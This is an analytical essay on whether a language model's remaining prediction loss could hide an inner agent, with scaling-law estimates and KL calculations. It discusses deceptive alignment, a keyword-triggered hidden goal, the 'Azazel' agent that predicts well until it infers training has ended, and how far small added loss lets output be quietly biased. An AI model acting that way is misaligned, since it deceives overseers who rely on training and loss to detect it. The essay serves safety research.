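# Whether a language model's remaining prediction error leaves room for a hidden agent to act unnoticed

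## The argument from good prediction and the objection from small errors

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. In the first stage of building one, called pretraining, companies run the program over an enormous collection of existing documents and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, the weights, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Later stages turn the result into a chat assistant or a coding agent. People who work on AI safety have argued about whether pretraining alone could produce a process inside the model that has its own goal and steers the output towards it. Some argue that a model this good at prediction has no room for such a process. Others respond that no real model predicts perfectly, and that a very small error can hide a large change in behaviour.

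### Scoring a predictor

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A predictor is a model trained only to give a probability to each possible next token of existing text. During pretraining, the model takes in the opening of a document and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, with the probabilities summing to 1. The document's true next token is then added to the opening, whichever token the model favoured, so the model writes none of the text itself. It then predicts the token after that.

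The penalty for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. The average penalty per token is the loss, or cross-entropy in the technical literature. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Take a document that opens "She put the kettle" and continues "on and made tea", and suppose that each of those last four words is one token:

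| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Penalty in nats |
|---|---|---|
| on | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| and | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| made | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| tea | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The penalties add up to about 4.6 nats, so the loss on this passage is about 1.15 nats per token. The four probabilities multiply to 0.01, and minus the natural logarithm of 0.01 is also about 4.6, so the total penalty depends only on the probability the model gave the whole passage. The probabilities it gave to "down" or "aside" affect the total only because they left less for "on".

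After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent works out which way to shift each weight to lower the loss on that batch, then shifts them all a little. This happens a very large number of times during training. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the text in the collection, not on how it arrived at them or what it would do with other text.

### The loss that no predictor can avoid

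No predictor can reach a loss of zero, because people could have continued most sentences in more than one way. Suppose that after some opening the next token is "yes" 80% of the time and "no" the other 20%. A predictor that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609, or about 0.500 nats, and no other pair of probabilities does better. That minimum is the entropy of the next token. Its average over all text is the entropy floor, which is the loss a perfect predictor would still have.

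Now take a model that gives "yes" 70% and "no" 30%. Its average loss is 0.526 nats. The extra 0.026 is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model, meaning the additional loss from predicting with one distribution when the data follow another. Write p for the true probability of each possible next token and q for the model's probability, and the general rule takes one line of algebra:

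loss = −Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q) = entropy floor + KL divergence

The KL term is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. It also depends on which distribution comes first. If the text always continues "yes" and a model gives "no" a probability of 1%, the extra loss is 0.01 nats per token. If the text continues "no" 1% of the time and the model gives "no" a probability of zero, the average loss is infinite. Neglecting things people do write therefore adds a lot to a model's loss, while leaving a small probability on things nobody writes adds very little.

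Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, used this identity to interpret the loss of real models, and called the two parts the irreducible and the reducible loss. Their interpretation assumes that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would match the true distribution exactly. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, traced the irreducible loss to information that is relevant to the output but missing from the input. A bigger model can't reduce this loss, but a longer or better-chosen input can.

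The reducible part of the loss has ordinary causes. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) divides it into two errors, one from limited data and one from a limited number of parameters. Any interference by an inner agent would fall in the same KL term, and the total wouldn't show whether the error came from interference or ignorance. Even separating reducible from unavoidable loss is hard in a particular case. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that the loss on a single word doesn't reveal how much of it was unavoidable, and that finding out would require asking humans what they would have expected.

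### Characters and inner agents

A good predictor of human writing has to predict people who want things. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a story completed by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model as it was after pretraining. Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a vice-president's job. David, who has been quietly pursuing the same job, gives her a lukewarm reference. His scheming is a reasonable prediction of how such a story goes, and a model that couldn't produce characters like him would have a higher loss.

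An inner agent is a goal-directed process inside the model whose goal is neither to predict the next token nor the goal of a character the model is portraying. To have a goal in this sense, the process must represent an outcome and choose what to do by reference to it, rather than merely tend to produce some result. Marks and colleagues compare such an agent to an actor playing Hamlet who has the prince call for higher pay for actors, a speech that nobody who knew the play would predict. In a language model, this kind of distortion is called a departure, meaning a systematic difference between the model's probabilities and the best prediction it could otherwise have made.

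The same essay describes two opposed views of the finished assistant. In the "masked shoggoth" view (a shoggoth is an alien creature, here wearing a friendly mask), the model has its own agency and plays its characters for its own reasons. In the "operating system" view, the model is a neutral engine, and any wants belong to the characters. Marks and colleagues leave the question open for assistants, but note that most people take the operating system view of models that have only been pretrained. A response to their essay, *are we aligning the model or just its mask*, connects the shoggoth to the older worry of deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues its own objectives while behaving well during training and testing.

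An inner agent could depart from the best next-token prediction even if its only goal were accurate prediction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists what a language model might be internally, from a loose collection of heuristics to a deceptive agent seeking power. One possibility is an agent that maximises its predictive accuracy over the long run. Such an agent might predict badly now to make later text easier to predict.

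### The argument, the concession and the keyword

"No, really, it predicts next tokens", a 2023 post on LessWrong, argues that training has optimised every part of the model for prediction. If some part served a separate goal, and serving it changed the output, the predictions would have been worse, and training would have removed the part or changed it to serve prediction. This argument rules out a second purpose that shows in the output, but it is compatible with elaborate machinery inside the model and with a mechanism that doesn't look like prediction from the inside. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* illustrates the last point with a person doing a maths problem, who goes through the steps with no sense of predicting anything.

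*Using predictors in corrigible systems*, an essay on building AI that lets people correct it and shut it down, contains a stricter version. It assumes an idealised predictor whose probabilities never deviate systematically from well-calibrated ones, so that, for example, tokens given a 30% probability turn up 30% of the time. Acting on a goal beyond the current prediction would have to bias some output. By assumption there are no such biases, so there is "no room" for the goal. The essay also has to exclude cases where several different predictions would be equally good, as with a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a predictor could then choose among them to serve another goal without becoming less accurate.

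This is close to true by definition in the ideal case. A real model has a KL term above zero, so the conclusion depends on how large that term is and what a hidden agent could do without exceeding it.

In the comments, the post's author conceded that "rare or small deviations" may remain after training, but added that only the rare ones matter for a takeover, meaning an AI seizing control from people. Presumably, slight changes in everyday word choice give an agent very little influence, whereas one drastic act at a well-chosen moment might be enough. That is plausible for any single token, but less obvious for a long document, where many slight changes in the same direction could add up.

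Another commenter in the thread objected that a tiny predictive error can hide a lot of goal-directedness. The commenter's example was a keyword with a probability of one in a trillion per token. A model could predict faithfully until the keyword appeared, then pursue a goal of its own. Its average loss on ordinary text would be almost exactly that of a model that always predicted faithfully, no matter what it did after the keyword.

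The example works because loss is an average, so a mistake that the model rarely has occasion to make can add little to it, however much harm the mistake does. The objection is therefore right that a low loss alone doesn't rule out a dangerous departure, but it shows only that one is possible. The commenter's model would need machinery to recognise the keyword, hold a goal and pursue it. Something in training must have built that machinery and then left it in place, although it almost never runs. The post's argument depends on training being sensitive enough to remove departures that add almost nothing to the loss, and much of the disagreement is about how sensitive training is.

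### How hard training presses

Carlsmith, in *On "slack" in training*, uses "slack" to mean the degree to which training tolerates a model that does less well than it could. When slack is low, the fact that a model would score worse than its abilities allow is a strong reason to think training won't produce it. That reason weakens as slack increases, leaving a wider range of models possible. Carlsmith compares low slack to a finance firm that fires anyone who falls behind on profits, and high slack to a firm where people drink martinis at lunch and only have to make some money sometimes.

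The definition of slack uses reward, the score in reinforcement learning, where developers rate what a model does and strengthen whatever rates well. In pretraining, a low loss takes the place of a high reward. Carlsmith tentatively thinks pretraining seems to have less slack than reinforcement learning. This is somewhat plausible, since every token of the training text yields a penalty. He also thinks developers could plausibly reduce slack by training for longer and on more data. But he qualifies his ranking of the two stages with "naively", admits he has no good way to make the notion of slack precise, and allows that the notion may mislead.

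If Carlsmith is right about pretraining, that supports the argument from good prediction, but only for the text used in training. He distinguishes slack from the variety of the training inputs. Suppose a model is rewarded for collecting gold coins in an environment where coins are the only gold things. A model that wants coins and a model that wants anything gold will score the same, however strict the training, until they encounter some other gold object, such as a gold cupcake. The keyword can work the same way. If it never occurs in the training text, what the model would do after it has no effect on the training loss, so even training with no slack wouldn't rule out a hidden agent that acts only after the keyword.

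Hubinger and colleagues give a different reason for optimism about predictors, one that doesn't depend on the size of the error. They ask how complicated a goal is to specify for a model that already understands the world. "Satisfy human preferences" is complicated because it requires defining what counts as a preference and whose preferences count. This gives an advantage to a deceptive model, which can hold a much simpler goal and work out along the way what its trainers want to see. The advantage is far smaller when the goal is prediction. Nearly all the difficulty of predicting text lies in modelling the world, which a deceptive model would also have to do, and the remaining instruction to minimise the loss is almost trivial to encode. They add that a deceptive model needs to plan for the long term and understand its own situation, and that pretraining gives no direct incentive for the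 first and only a slight one for the second.

They don't consider the question settled. A predictor also needs some notion of where its data come from, and specifying how that notion should extend to unfamiliar cases is not so simple. A power-seeking goal might be simpler to specify. And a model that predicts humans well must already contain machinery for long-term planning, which training could repurpose. They claim only that prediction is the easiest goal to instil that they know of.

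They also describe what an agent with some other goal would have to do to get through pretraining. It would either give up some predictive performance by aiming at something other than prediction, or predict well in order to survive training. The argument from good prediction applies mainly to the agent that gives up performance and is much weaker against one that predicts well on purpose.

Scherlis describes such an agent in *Inner Misalignment in "Simulator" LLMs*. He is responding to people who are reassured by the idea that language models are simulators, which produce characters and have no stake in what the characters do. Suppose, he writes, that training amounts to a search through programs, and that it finds one that simulates a demon called Azazel, tells him he is inside a language model, shows him the text so far, and outputs whatever he chooses. Azazel wants paperclips. He predicts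 each token as well as he can so that training keeps the program. Once people rely on the model for important decisions, he works out from the prompts that training has ended, and stops predicting as well as he can. Until then, every character the model produced, from Darth Vader to the helpful assistant, looked just as it would have if the model were a simulator. Scherlis concludes that the simulator picture "does nothing for the inner-alignment problem for LLMs", although he regards the danger as mostly theoretical for now. People disagree about whether gradient descent could ever find anything like Azazel.

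Azazel doesn't need prediction error to stay hidden. During training, his only handicap is the share of the model's finite capacity that he uses for plotting instead of predicting. If that share is negligible, his loss matches an honest predictor's, and measuring it more precisely won't expose him. The size of the remaining error matters for agents that act, at least occasionally, on text like the training data.

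### Three quantities

For agents that do act there, the dispute comes down to three questions.

A trained model's reducible loss is the amount by which its loss exceeds the floor, and all the model's departures together can't add more than this to its loss. Departures raise the loss above what the model could otherwise have achieved, which can't be below the floor. Only the total loss is directly measurable, so this limit is only as reliable as the estimate of the floor.

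How much a departure adds to the model's average prediction error depends on how often the occasion for it arises and how far the model's probabilities then move. A departure triggered by the keyword is one extreme, very rare and as large as one likes. A faint bias in every sentence is the opposite extreme, and it could add the same average error.

Whether a departure goes unnoticed depends on how it might be detected. Gradient descent might correct it without anyone knowing it was there. An engineer might see a brief rise in the loss, or a tester might find a pattern by comparing the model's continuations with real ones. These detectors have different thresholds, so a departure too small for one to detect may be large enough for another.

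## How much loss remains in a trained language model

A model's loss on text it hasn't seen is easy to measure, but the entropy floor is harder to determine because nobody has a perfect predictor to run on the same text. Researchers instead train models of many sizes and estimate the loss they approach as size increases.

### Reading the floor off a curve

The researchers train models of many sizes on different amounts of text from one source and record the loss each model ends with. They then look for the curve of the following form that passes closest to all the results:

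L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants, which the researchers choose to fit the data. A/N^α is the loss that comes from limited size, since a small model can't store or compute everything that would help it predict. B/D^β is the loss that comes from limited data, since some patterns turn up too rarely in D tokens for any model to learn them. Both terms shrink ever more slowly as the model and its training text grow. With α at about 0.35, doubling the parameters removes only about a fifth of the size term.

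E is the loss that would remain with infinite parameters (N) and infinite training data (D). Researchers interpret it as the entropy floor, which assumes, as Henighan and colleagues do, that such a model would match the true distribution.

The best-known data of this kind come from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2022 trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more text, and they used the answer to build Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. As a by-product, their fit put the loss floor at 1.6934 nats per token.

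Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce that fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the results from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. Their fit to those points gave a floor of 1.8172, with a standard error of 0.03.

Most of the disagreement comes from a mistake in the 2022 fit. Hoffmann's team averaged the fitting errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the program searching for the best constants stop too early. One of the lead authors later confirmed this. The 2024 fit deserves more weight because it matches the recovered data better and implies that the best ratio for a given amount of compute is about 20 training tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's team got the same ratio from two other methods and used it for Chinchilla, whereas the 2022 fit implies about 70. However,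 Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses off the chart only to within about 0.01.

### A worked example

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. With the constants from the 2022 fit, the two shrinking terms are:

406.4 / (405 × 10⁹)^0.3392 = 0.047

410.7 / (15.6 × 10¹²)^0.2849 = 0.072

The reducible loss is their sum, 0.119 nats per token, or 0.075 with the 2024 constants. The table also includes a much smaller model for comparison, with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens.

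| Model | Fit | Floor | From limited size | From limited data | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 0.360 | 0.477 | 0.837 | 2.53 |
| 1 billion parameters | 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.713 | 2.53 |
| 405 billion parameters | 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 0.047 | 0.072 | 0.119 | 1.81 |
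| 405 billion parameters | 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.075 | 1.89 |

A reducible loss of 0.075 means that the model gives the actual next token, on a geometric average, about 93% of the probability that a perfect predictor would. At 0.119, the figure is about 89%. By either fit, only 4% to 7% of the loss of a model this size is reducible.

For the small model, the two fits give totals within a thousandth of a nat of each other, but their floors differ by 0.12 nats. Measurements at that scale can't show which floor is right, because both fits match them. At 405 billion parameters the totals differ, and the 2022 fit's total is slightly below the 2024 fit's floor, which would be impossible if the 2024 floor were right.

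The two floors differ by about as much as the larger estimate of reducible loss. The method has this problem in general, because reducible loss in a good model is a small difference between two much larger numbers. An error of a few per cent in the floor can double the estimate or reduce it to zero. Even the standard error of 0.03 in the 2024 floor is 40% of the 0.075 estimate of reducible loss.

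The example is only illustrative for Llama itself. The constants all apply to one collection of text and one tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), and Meta used others. Cleaner text alone would change the floor. The calculation estimates the loss that a model of Llama's size might have had left if Hoffmann's team had trained it on more of their own text, by their own methods. It also extrapolates the formula far beyond their experiments, to a model about 25 times the size of their largest and a training text about 31 times the length of their longest.

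### Curves that fit equally well

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found that the uncertainty about the floor seen in the two Chinchilla fits does not come only from mistakes in fitting. They fitted the usual formula to each of four published series of models, including the recovered Chinchilla data and Meta's results for Llama 3, using the standard method of starting the search from a grid of initial guesses (3,125 in this case) and keeping the best result. Then they searched for other sets of constants that fitted the same data at least as well, and compared the predictions for a training run with 300 times the computing power of the largest one in the series.

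Equally good fits gave very different estimates of the computing power needed to reach the same target loss. Depending on the series, the most pessimistic estimate was 14 to 146 times the most optimistic. Some of the spread came from poor searching, since the standard procedure missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. Better searching wouldn't remove all of it, because in an artificial data set Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible and still differed by a factor of about 75.

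These factors matter less here than their size suggests, because they measure computing power and the loss curve is nearly flat at this scale. In the 405-billion-parameter example with the 2024 constants, multiplying the computing power by 14, with the increase divided evenly between parameters and tokens, would lower the reducible loss from 0.075 to 0.047 nats per token. Multiplying it by 146 would lower the loss to 0.031. A disagreement of that size about computing power therefore amounts to roughly 0.03 or 0.04 nats per token, which is still between a third and three-fifths of the reducible loss.

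Treating E as the floor has another problem, which more careful fitting wouldn't solve. E includes any part of the loss that doesn't shrink as models and data grow. If a defect raised the loss of every model in the series by 0.01 nats, the fit would count that 0.01 as part of the floor and leave it out of the estimate of reducible loss. That estimate is therefore not a strict upper limit on departures. This probably matters little for hidden agents. The estimate would miss an agent's effect in this way only if the agent were already active in the models with 70 million parameters and raised their loss by as much as it raised that of the large ones, which is hard to believe.

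A fitted floor can also be too high for the more innocent reason that some predictable text takes too much computation for the model to predict. Suppose a web page names a random-number program, gives the starting value, and lists ten thousand digits of its output. The digits follow entirely from what comes before them, so their true entropy is zero. But no ordinary language model could run the program internally, so its loss would be about 2.3 nats per digit, the same as for a blind guess among ten. Wilson (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, calls this sort of content "time-bounded entropy", meaning what looks random to an observer with limited computing power, and separates it from the structure that such an observer can learn.

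Larger models of the same kind would predict the digits no better, so the loss on the digits would be included in the irreducible term E. The model's divergence from the true distribution would then exceed the fitted reducible loss. But the extra divergence gives a hidden agent no more room to act, because the model could never have predicted those digits.

### The floor depends on how much text comes before

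The floor, treated so far as a single number for a collection of text, depends on how much of a document the predictor has already seen. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next letter of a passage. When they had seen 100 letters, his lower and upper bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, and the results seemed to be levelling off at around that length.

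Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, played the same game with language models in place of people. They ran four models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on tens of thousands of long passages from the web and recorded the average penalty at each distance into the passage. Since no predictor can beat the entropy on average, each penalty is an upper limit on the entropy at that distance. At 100 characters the results were within Shannon's bounds, but the penalty kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest distance they could follow it.

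Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, which suggests that the fall in loss reflects the text more than the models. A check that used no language model supports this, since it found that characters thousands of places apart in the raw text were still slightly correlated. For poetry, the loss seemed to reach a real plateau. For web text, Scheibner and colleagues consider their results compatible with an old conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero, though the fall is much slower than shorter passages would have suggested.

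That conjecture may well be wrong, but the fall up to 10,000 characters shows that web text has no single floor. A fitted E averages over all positions in the stretches of text that the models read during training. With longer stretches, the floor drops and some of the loss that was unavoidable becomes reducible. A model may also take a long time to learn to reduce it. When Scheibner and colleagues trained one of the models themselves, its predictions after a short opening soon stopped improving, while those deep into a passage improved much more slowly.

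These results are in bits per character, so converting between them and nats per token requires the average token length. With the tokenizer of OLMo 2, one of the four models, a token of web text averages 4.79 characters, so one nat per token is 1.443/4.79, or about 0.30 bits per character. At that rate, the two Chinchilla floors are 0.51 and 0.55 bits per character, a little below Shannon's range, and the reducible loss in the 405-billion-parameter example is between 0.02 and 0.04 bits per character.

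A model's own uncertainty does not reliably show how close the model is to the true distribution. One can calculate a model's expected loss, which is the loss it would have on average if its probabilities were right. For three of the four models, Scheibner and colleagues found that expected and actual loss agreed closely late in the passages. A model that had nearly reached the true distribution would produce this agreement, but they point out that it can also arise in other ways.

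A model can be well calibrated and still have a loss far above the floor. In the earlier example, the next token is "yes" 80% of the time. A predictor that always gives "yes" a probability of 80% has an expected loss of 0.500 nats, calculated from its own probabilities, and its actual average loss is also 0.500 nats. But if something on the previous page determines the answer every time and the predictor doesn't use it, the floor is zero and the whole 0.500 nats is reducible, even though the predictor's probabilities exactly match how often "yes" occurs.

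### Figures from recent models

The Chinchilla data are more than four years old, and until recently the leading companies almost never published the losses of their own models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released a series of them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), where he proposed that companies use loss to agree on limits to the pace of AI development. He reported "log-perplexity", which is the same quantity as loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the calculation uses natural logarithms, so the figures are in nats per token.

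The test data were code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company had kept out of training. Code is presumably easier to predict than web text, which would explain why every figure is far below the Chinchilla floors. OpenAI doesn't know where the floor lies on this data either. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor among four difficulties that Pachocki himself raised.

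Even so, the series gives a lower bound on an older model's reducible loss without fitting a curve. A newer model's loss can't be below the floor, so if an older model has a higher loss on the same data, at least the difference between them was reducible. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, gives the losses of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an unnamed model, the best recent one that Pachocki mentions. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives those of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The last column of the table uses the unnamed model as the baseline.

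| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code, nats per token | Reducible loss, at least |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Unnamed recent model | 0.76 | unknown |

The measurements behind this comparison may be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that the figures may not allow for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. That would affect the first two rows of the table more than the others. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's suggestion but doesn't rule it out.

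The shape of the loss curve is an unreliable guide to where the floor is. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) drew two straight lines through the results for OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 nats a year, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Someone who saw only the slower period could reasonably have concluded that the models had nearly reached the floor, but would have underestimated the remaining gap by at least 0.14 nats.

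The Chinchilla formula can't explain a change like this unless the models or their training texts suddenly became much larger. At Anthropic, at least, more computing doesn't seem to have been the main cause of recent progress. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. By the usual rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ in 2024. Better training methods seem to account for much of the progress. A formula in N and D describes a single training method, and a better method can lower the loss at the same N and D. Part of the loss that an older fit attributed to limited size or limited data, and perhaps part of what it attributed to the floor, was therefore due to the old training method.

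Anthropic responded in December with its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The heights of the two companies' curves can't be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Kaplan also points out that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, although their scores on an index of general capability rise from 127 to 149. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, and pretraining loss doesn't measure how later training changes a model's behaviour.

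The only hint of how much reducible loss remains in the best recent model is Pachocki's extrapolation to losses of 0.68 to 0.70 on the same data. If a future model reaches that range, the current model, at 0.76, has at least 0.06 to 0.08 nats of reducible loss. That is close to the 0.075 that the 2024 Chinchilla constants give for a model of Llama's size, though the agreement is partly luck because one figure is for code and the other for general text. A tenth of a nat per token is a reasonable working figure for a strong model, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

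## What randomness and errors in the text allow

Only a few per cent of a strong model's loss on general text is reducible. The rest is the entropy floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have because people's writing is unpredictable. This floor can look like good cover for a hidden agent. If it is well over a nat per token, an agent could perhaps choose some tokens in its own favour and go unnoticed in the randomness.

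Randomness in the text sets a minimum prediction error for every predictor, and any departure from the text's true probabilities adds to that error. Randomness does affect how far an agent can shift the model's output for a given increase in prediction error. Mistakes in the training text also affect this, but only for very small shifts.

### The floor is not spare loss

The extra loss from predicting with probabilities q when the true ones are p is the KL divergence, Σ p ln(p/q). Two lines prove that it is never negative:

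Σ p ln(p/q) = −Σ p ln(q/p)

−Σ p ln(q/p) ≥ −Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ p − Σ q = 0

The second line holds because ln x is never more than x − 1, and equals it only when x is 1. The true probabilities therefore have the lowest possible loss, and any others have a higher one. The entropy of the token appears in both losses and cancels, so an agent has no more room to change the probabilities without raising the loss when a token has five nats of entropy than when it has none.

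A better model doesn't have a lower minimum possible loss either, because that minimum is the entropy of the text, which *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out is strictly a property of the data. If two models read the same tokens with the same context, any difference between their losses is a difference in KL divergence.

The floor makes departures look smaller than they are. In the 405-billion-parameter example, a departure that added 0.05 nats per token to the loss would be less than 3% of the total loss but two-thirds of the smaller estimate of reducible loss. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* describes the same illusion in another setting. Ten times as much training text lowers a model's total loss only slightly, because most of the loss is entropy that no amount of text could remove. But the part due to limited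 data falls by about half, which makes the large improvement in the model's abilities less puzzling.

The proof concerns only averages over fresh text. On a page the model has memorised, its loss can fall below the floor, because it no longer has to guess what the writer chose. In *Know Your Limits*, Badger and Neligeorge (2025) estimated each token's entropy and trained small models to bring their loss close to those estimates without going below them. These models predicted new text better than models trained in the usual way. Memorisation probably matters little in large-scale pretraining, where a model typically reads each document once or a few times and ends with nearly the same loss on new text as on its training text. Even on a memorised page, an agent's interference would raise the loss above what the model could otherwise have reached.

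### How far a small cost can move an uncertain choice

Suppose an agent wants the output to have more of some feature f. For example, f could be 1 for words that flatter a particular company and 0 for all other words. A cheap way to get more of it is to tilt the distribution, which means multiplying each token's probability by e^(λf) and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1:

q = p e^(λf) / Z, where Z = Σ p e^(λf)

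The number λ sets the strength of the tilt. Substituting this q into the KL divergence gives ln Z − λ × (average of f). For small λ, ln Z is approximately λ × (average of f) + λ²Var(f)/2, where Var(f) is the variance of f under the true probabilities. The first term cancels, which leaves the cost. The shift, meaning the change in the average of f, comes from differentiating ln Z with respect to λ:

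cost ≈ λ²Var(f)/2

shift ≈ λVar(f)

shift ≈ √(2 × Var(f) × cost)

The prediction error an agent adds grows with the square of the shift, so a tenth of the shift adds only a hundredth of the error. Randomness helps an agent because Var(f) is largest when the text could go either way, and a larger Var(f) allows a larger shift for the same added error.

For a feature that is either present or absent, Var(f) is the probability that it is present times the probability that it is absent. If both are equally likely, Var(f) is 0.25, and an increase of 0.0001 nats in prediction error allows a shift of √(2 × 0.25 × 0.0001), or about 0.7 percentage points. The table gives exact figures for the same increase at other starting probabilities.

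| How often the text has the feature | How often the model predicts it, at a cost of 0.0001 nats | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.71% | 0.71 |
| 10% | 10.43% | 0.43 |
| 1% | 1.15% | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.152% | 0.052 |
| Never | 0.01% | 0.01 |

The shift gets smaller down the table, but the relative change grows. The same 0.0001 nats that barely affects an even choice raises the probability of a one-in-a-thousand event by about half. An agent that wants to sway common choices and one that wants to make a rare event more likely would therefore get the most effect per nat in different parts of the text. The approximate formula is also less accurate for rare events, because the shift is no longer small compared with the starting probability. In the fourth row it gives 0.045 instead of 0.052.

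No other change to the probabilities does better than the top row. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of c can change the probability of any event by at most √(c/2), which is 0.71 percentage points when c is 0.0001. The tilt at a 50/50 choice almost reaches this limit. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* uses the same inequality to bound how often a model with a small excess loss can give a wrong answer to a question about the next word.

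The calculation so far applies the tilt to the true probabilities, but a real model's probabilities are less accurate. If the model's average of f differs from the text's, the change in loss has another term, λ times the difference. Suppose the model mentions the company's virtues too rarely. A slight tilt towards them would lower the loss by improving the predictions, and training would push the model the same way. Once the model's average matches the text's, this term vanishes and the squared term remains.

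### Where the next token is certain

A tilt has no effect where only one token can come next, because multiplying a probability of zero by any factor still gives zero. The formula gives the same result, since Var(f) is zero. To change the prediction there, the agent would have to move some probability ε from the right token to one that never occurs in that position. The right token would then have probability 1 − ε, and the loss would rise by −ln(1 − ε), which is approximately ε when ε is small.

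Here the added prediction error is proportional to the shift in probability. An extra 0.0001 nats allows a shift of only 0.01 percentage points, about a seventieth of what it allows when two options are equally likely.

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* gives an example of how much a mistake adds to a model's loss when the answer is certain. City councilmen refuse some demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", and a question asks who feared violence. People are sure it was the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that gives equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of 0.69 nats, all of it reducible. If both answers really were equally likely, the model would have the same loss, but none of it would be reducible.

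One formula covers both cases. If a token has a true probability m, which is small, and the agent adds ε to it at the expense of the other tokens, then:

cost ≈ ε − m ln(1 + ε/m)

When ε is much smaller than m, this is close to ε²/(2m), which is quadratic in ε, as for a tilt. When ε is much larger than m, it is close to ε, the value it would have if the token never occurred in the text. The transition happens where ε, the agent's addition, is about as large as m, the probability already there.

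An agent could probably influence matters of taste and emphasis with less added prediction error than matters of fact. A reviewer could call a meal good or excellent, and an essay could turn next to any of several topics. The closing bracket in a line of code and the last syllables of a long name are close to certain, so changing them would add much more error.

### Errors in the training text

Training text contains typing errors, scanning errors and garbled passages, together called label noise. A scanner that misreads "the" as "tbe" produces a document in which "tbe" is the next token, and the model gets the same penalty for failing to predict it as for failing to predict any other token. The best prediction of a noisy text therefore includes the noise. If a fraction η of tokens are errors, and the errors follow a distribution r, then the best prediction is:

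p(noisy) = (1 − η)p + ηr

Suppose one token in 20,000 is an error, drawn uniformly from the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Where the next token would otherwise be certain, the entropy rises from zero to about 0.0011 nats. Every predictor's average loss must be at least this high, so the noise doesn't create 0.0011 nats of spare loss. A model that gave errors no probability would do worse, with an infinite loss at the first error.

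But the noise puts some probability on tokens that would never otherwise occur. In this example each odd token gets 1/20,000 × 1/50,000, or 10⁻⁹, which is the m in the formula above. For a small enough addition, the loss therefore grows with the square of the addition instead of linearly.

| Probability the agent adds to an odd token | Cost in clean text, in nats | Cost in noisy text with m = 10⁻⁹, in nats |
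|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
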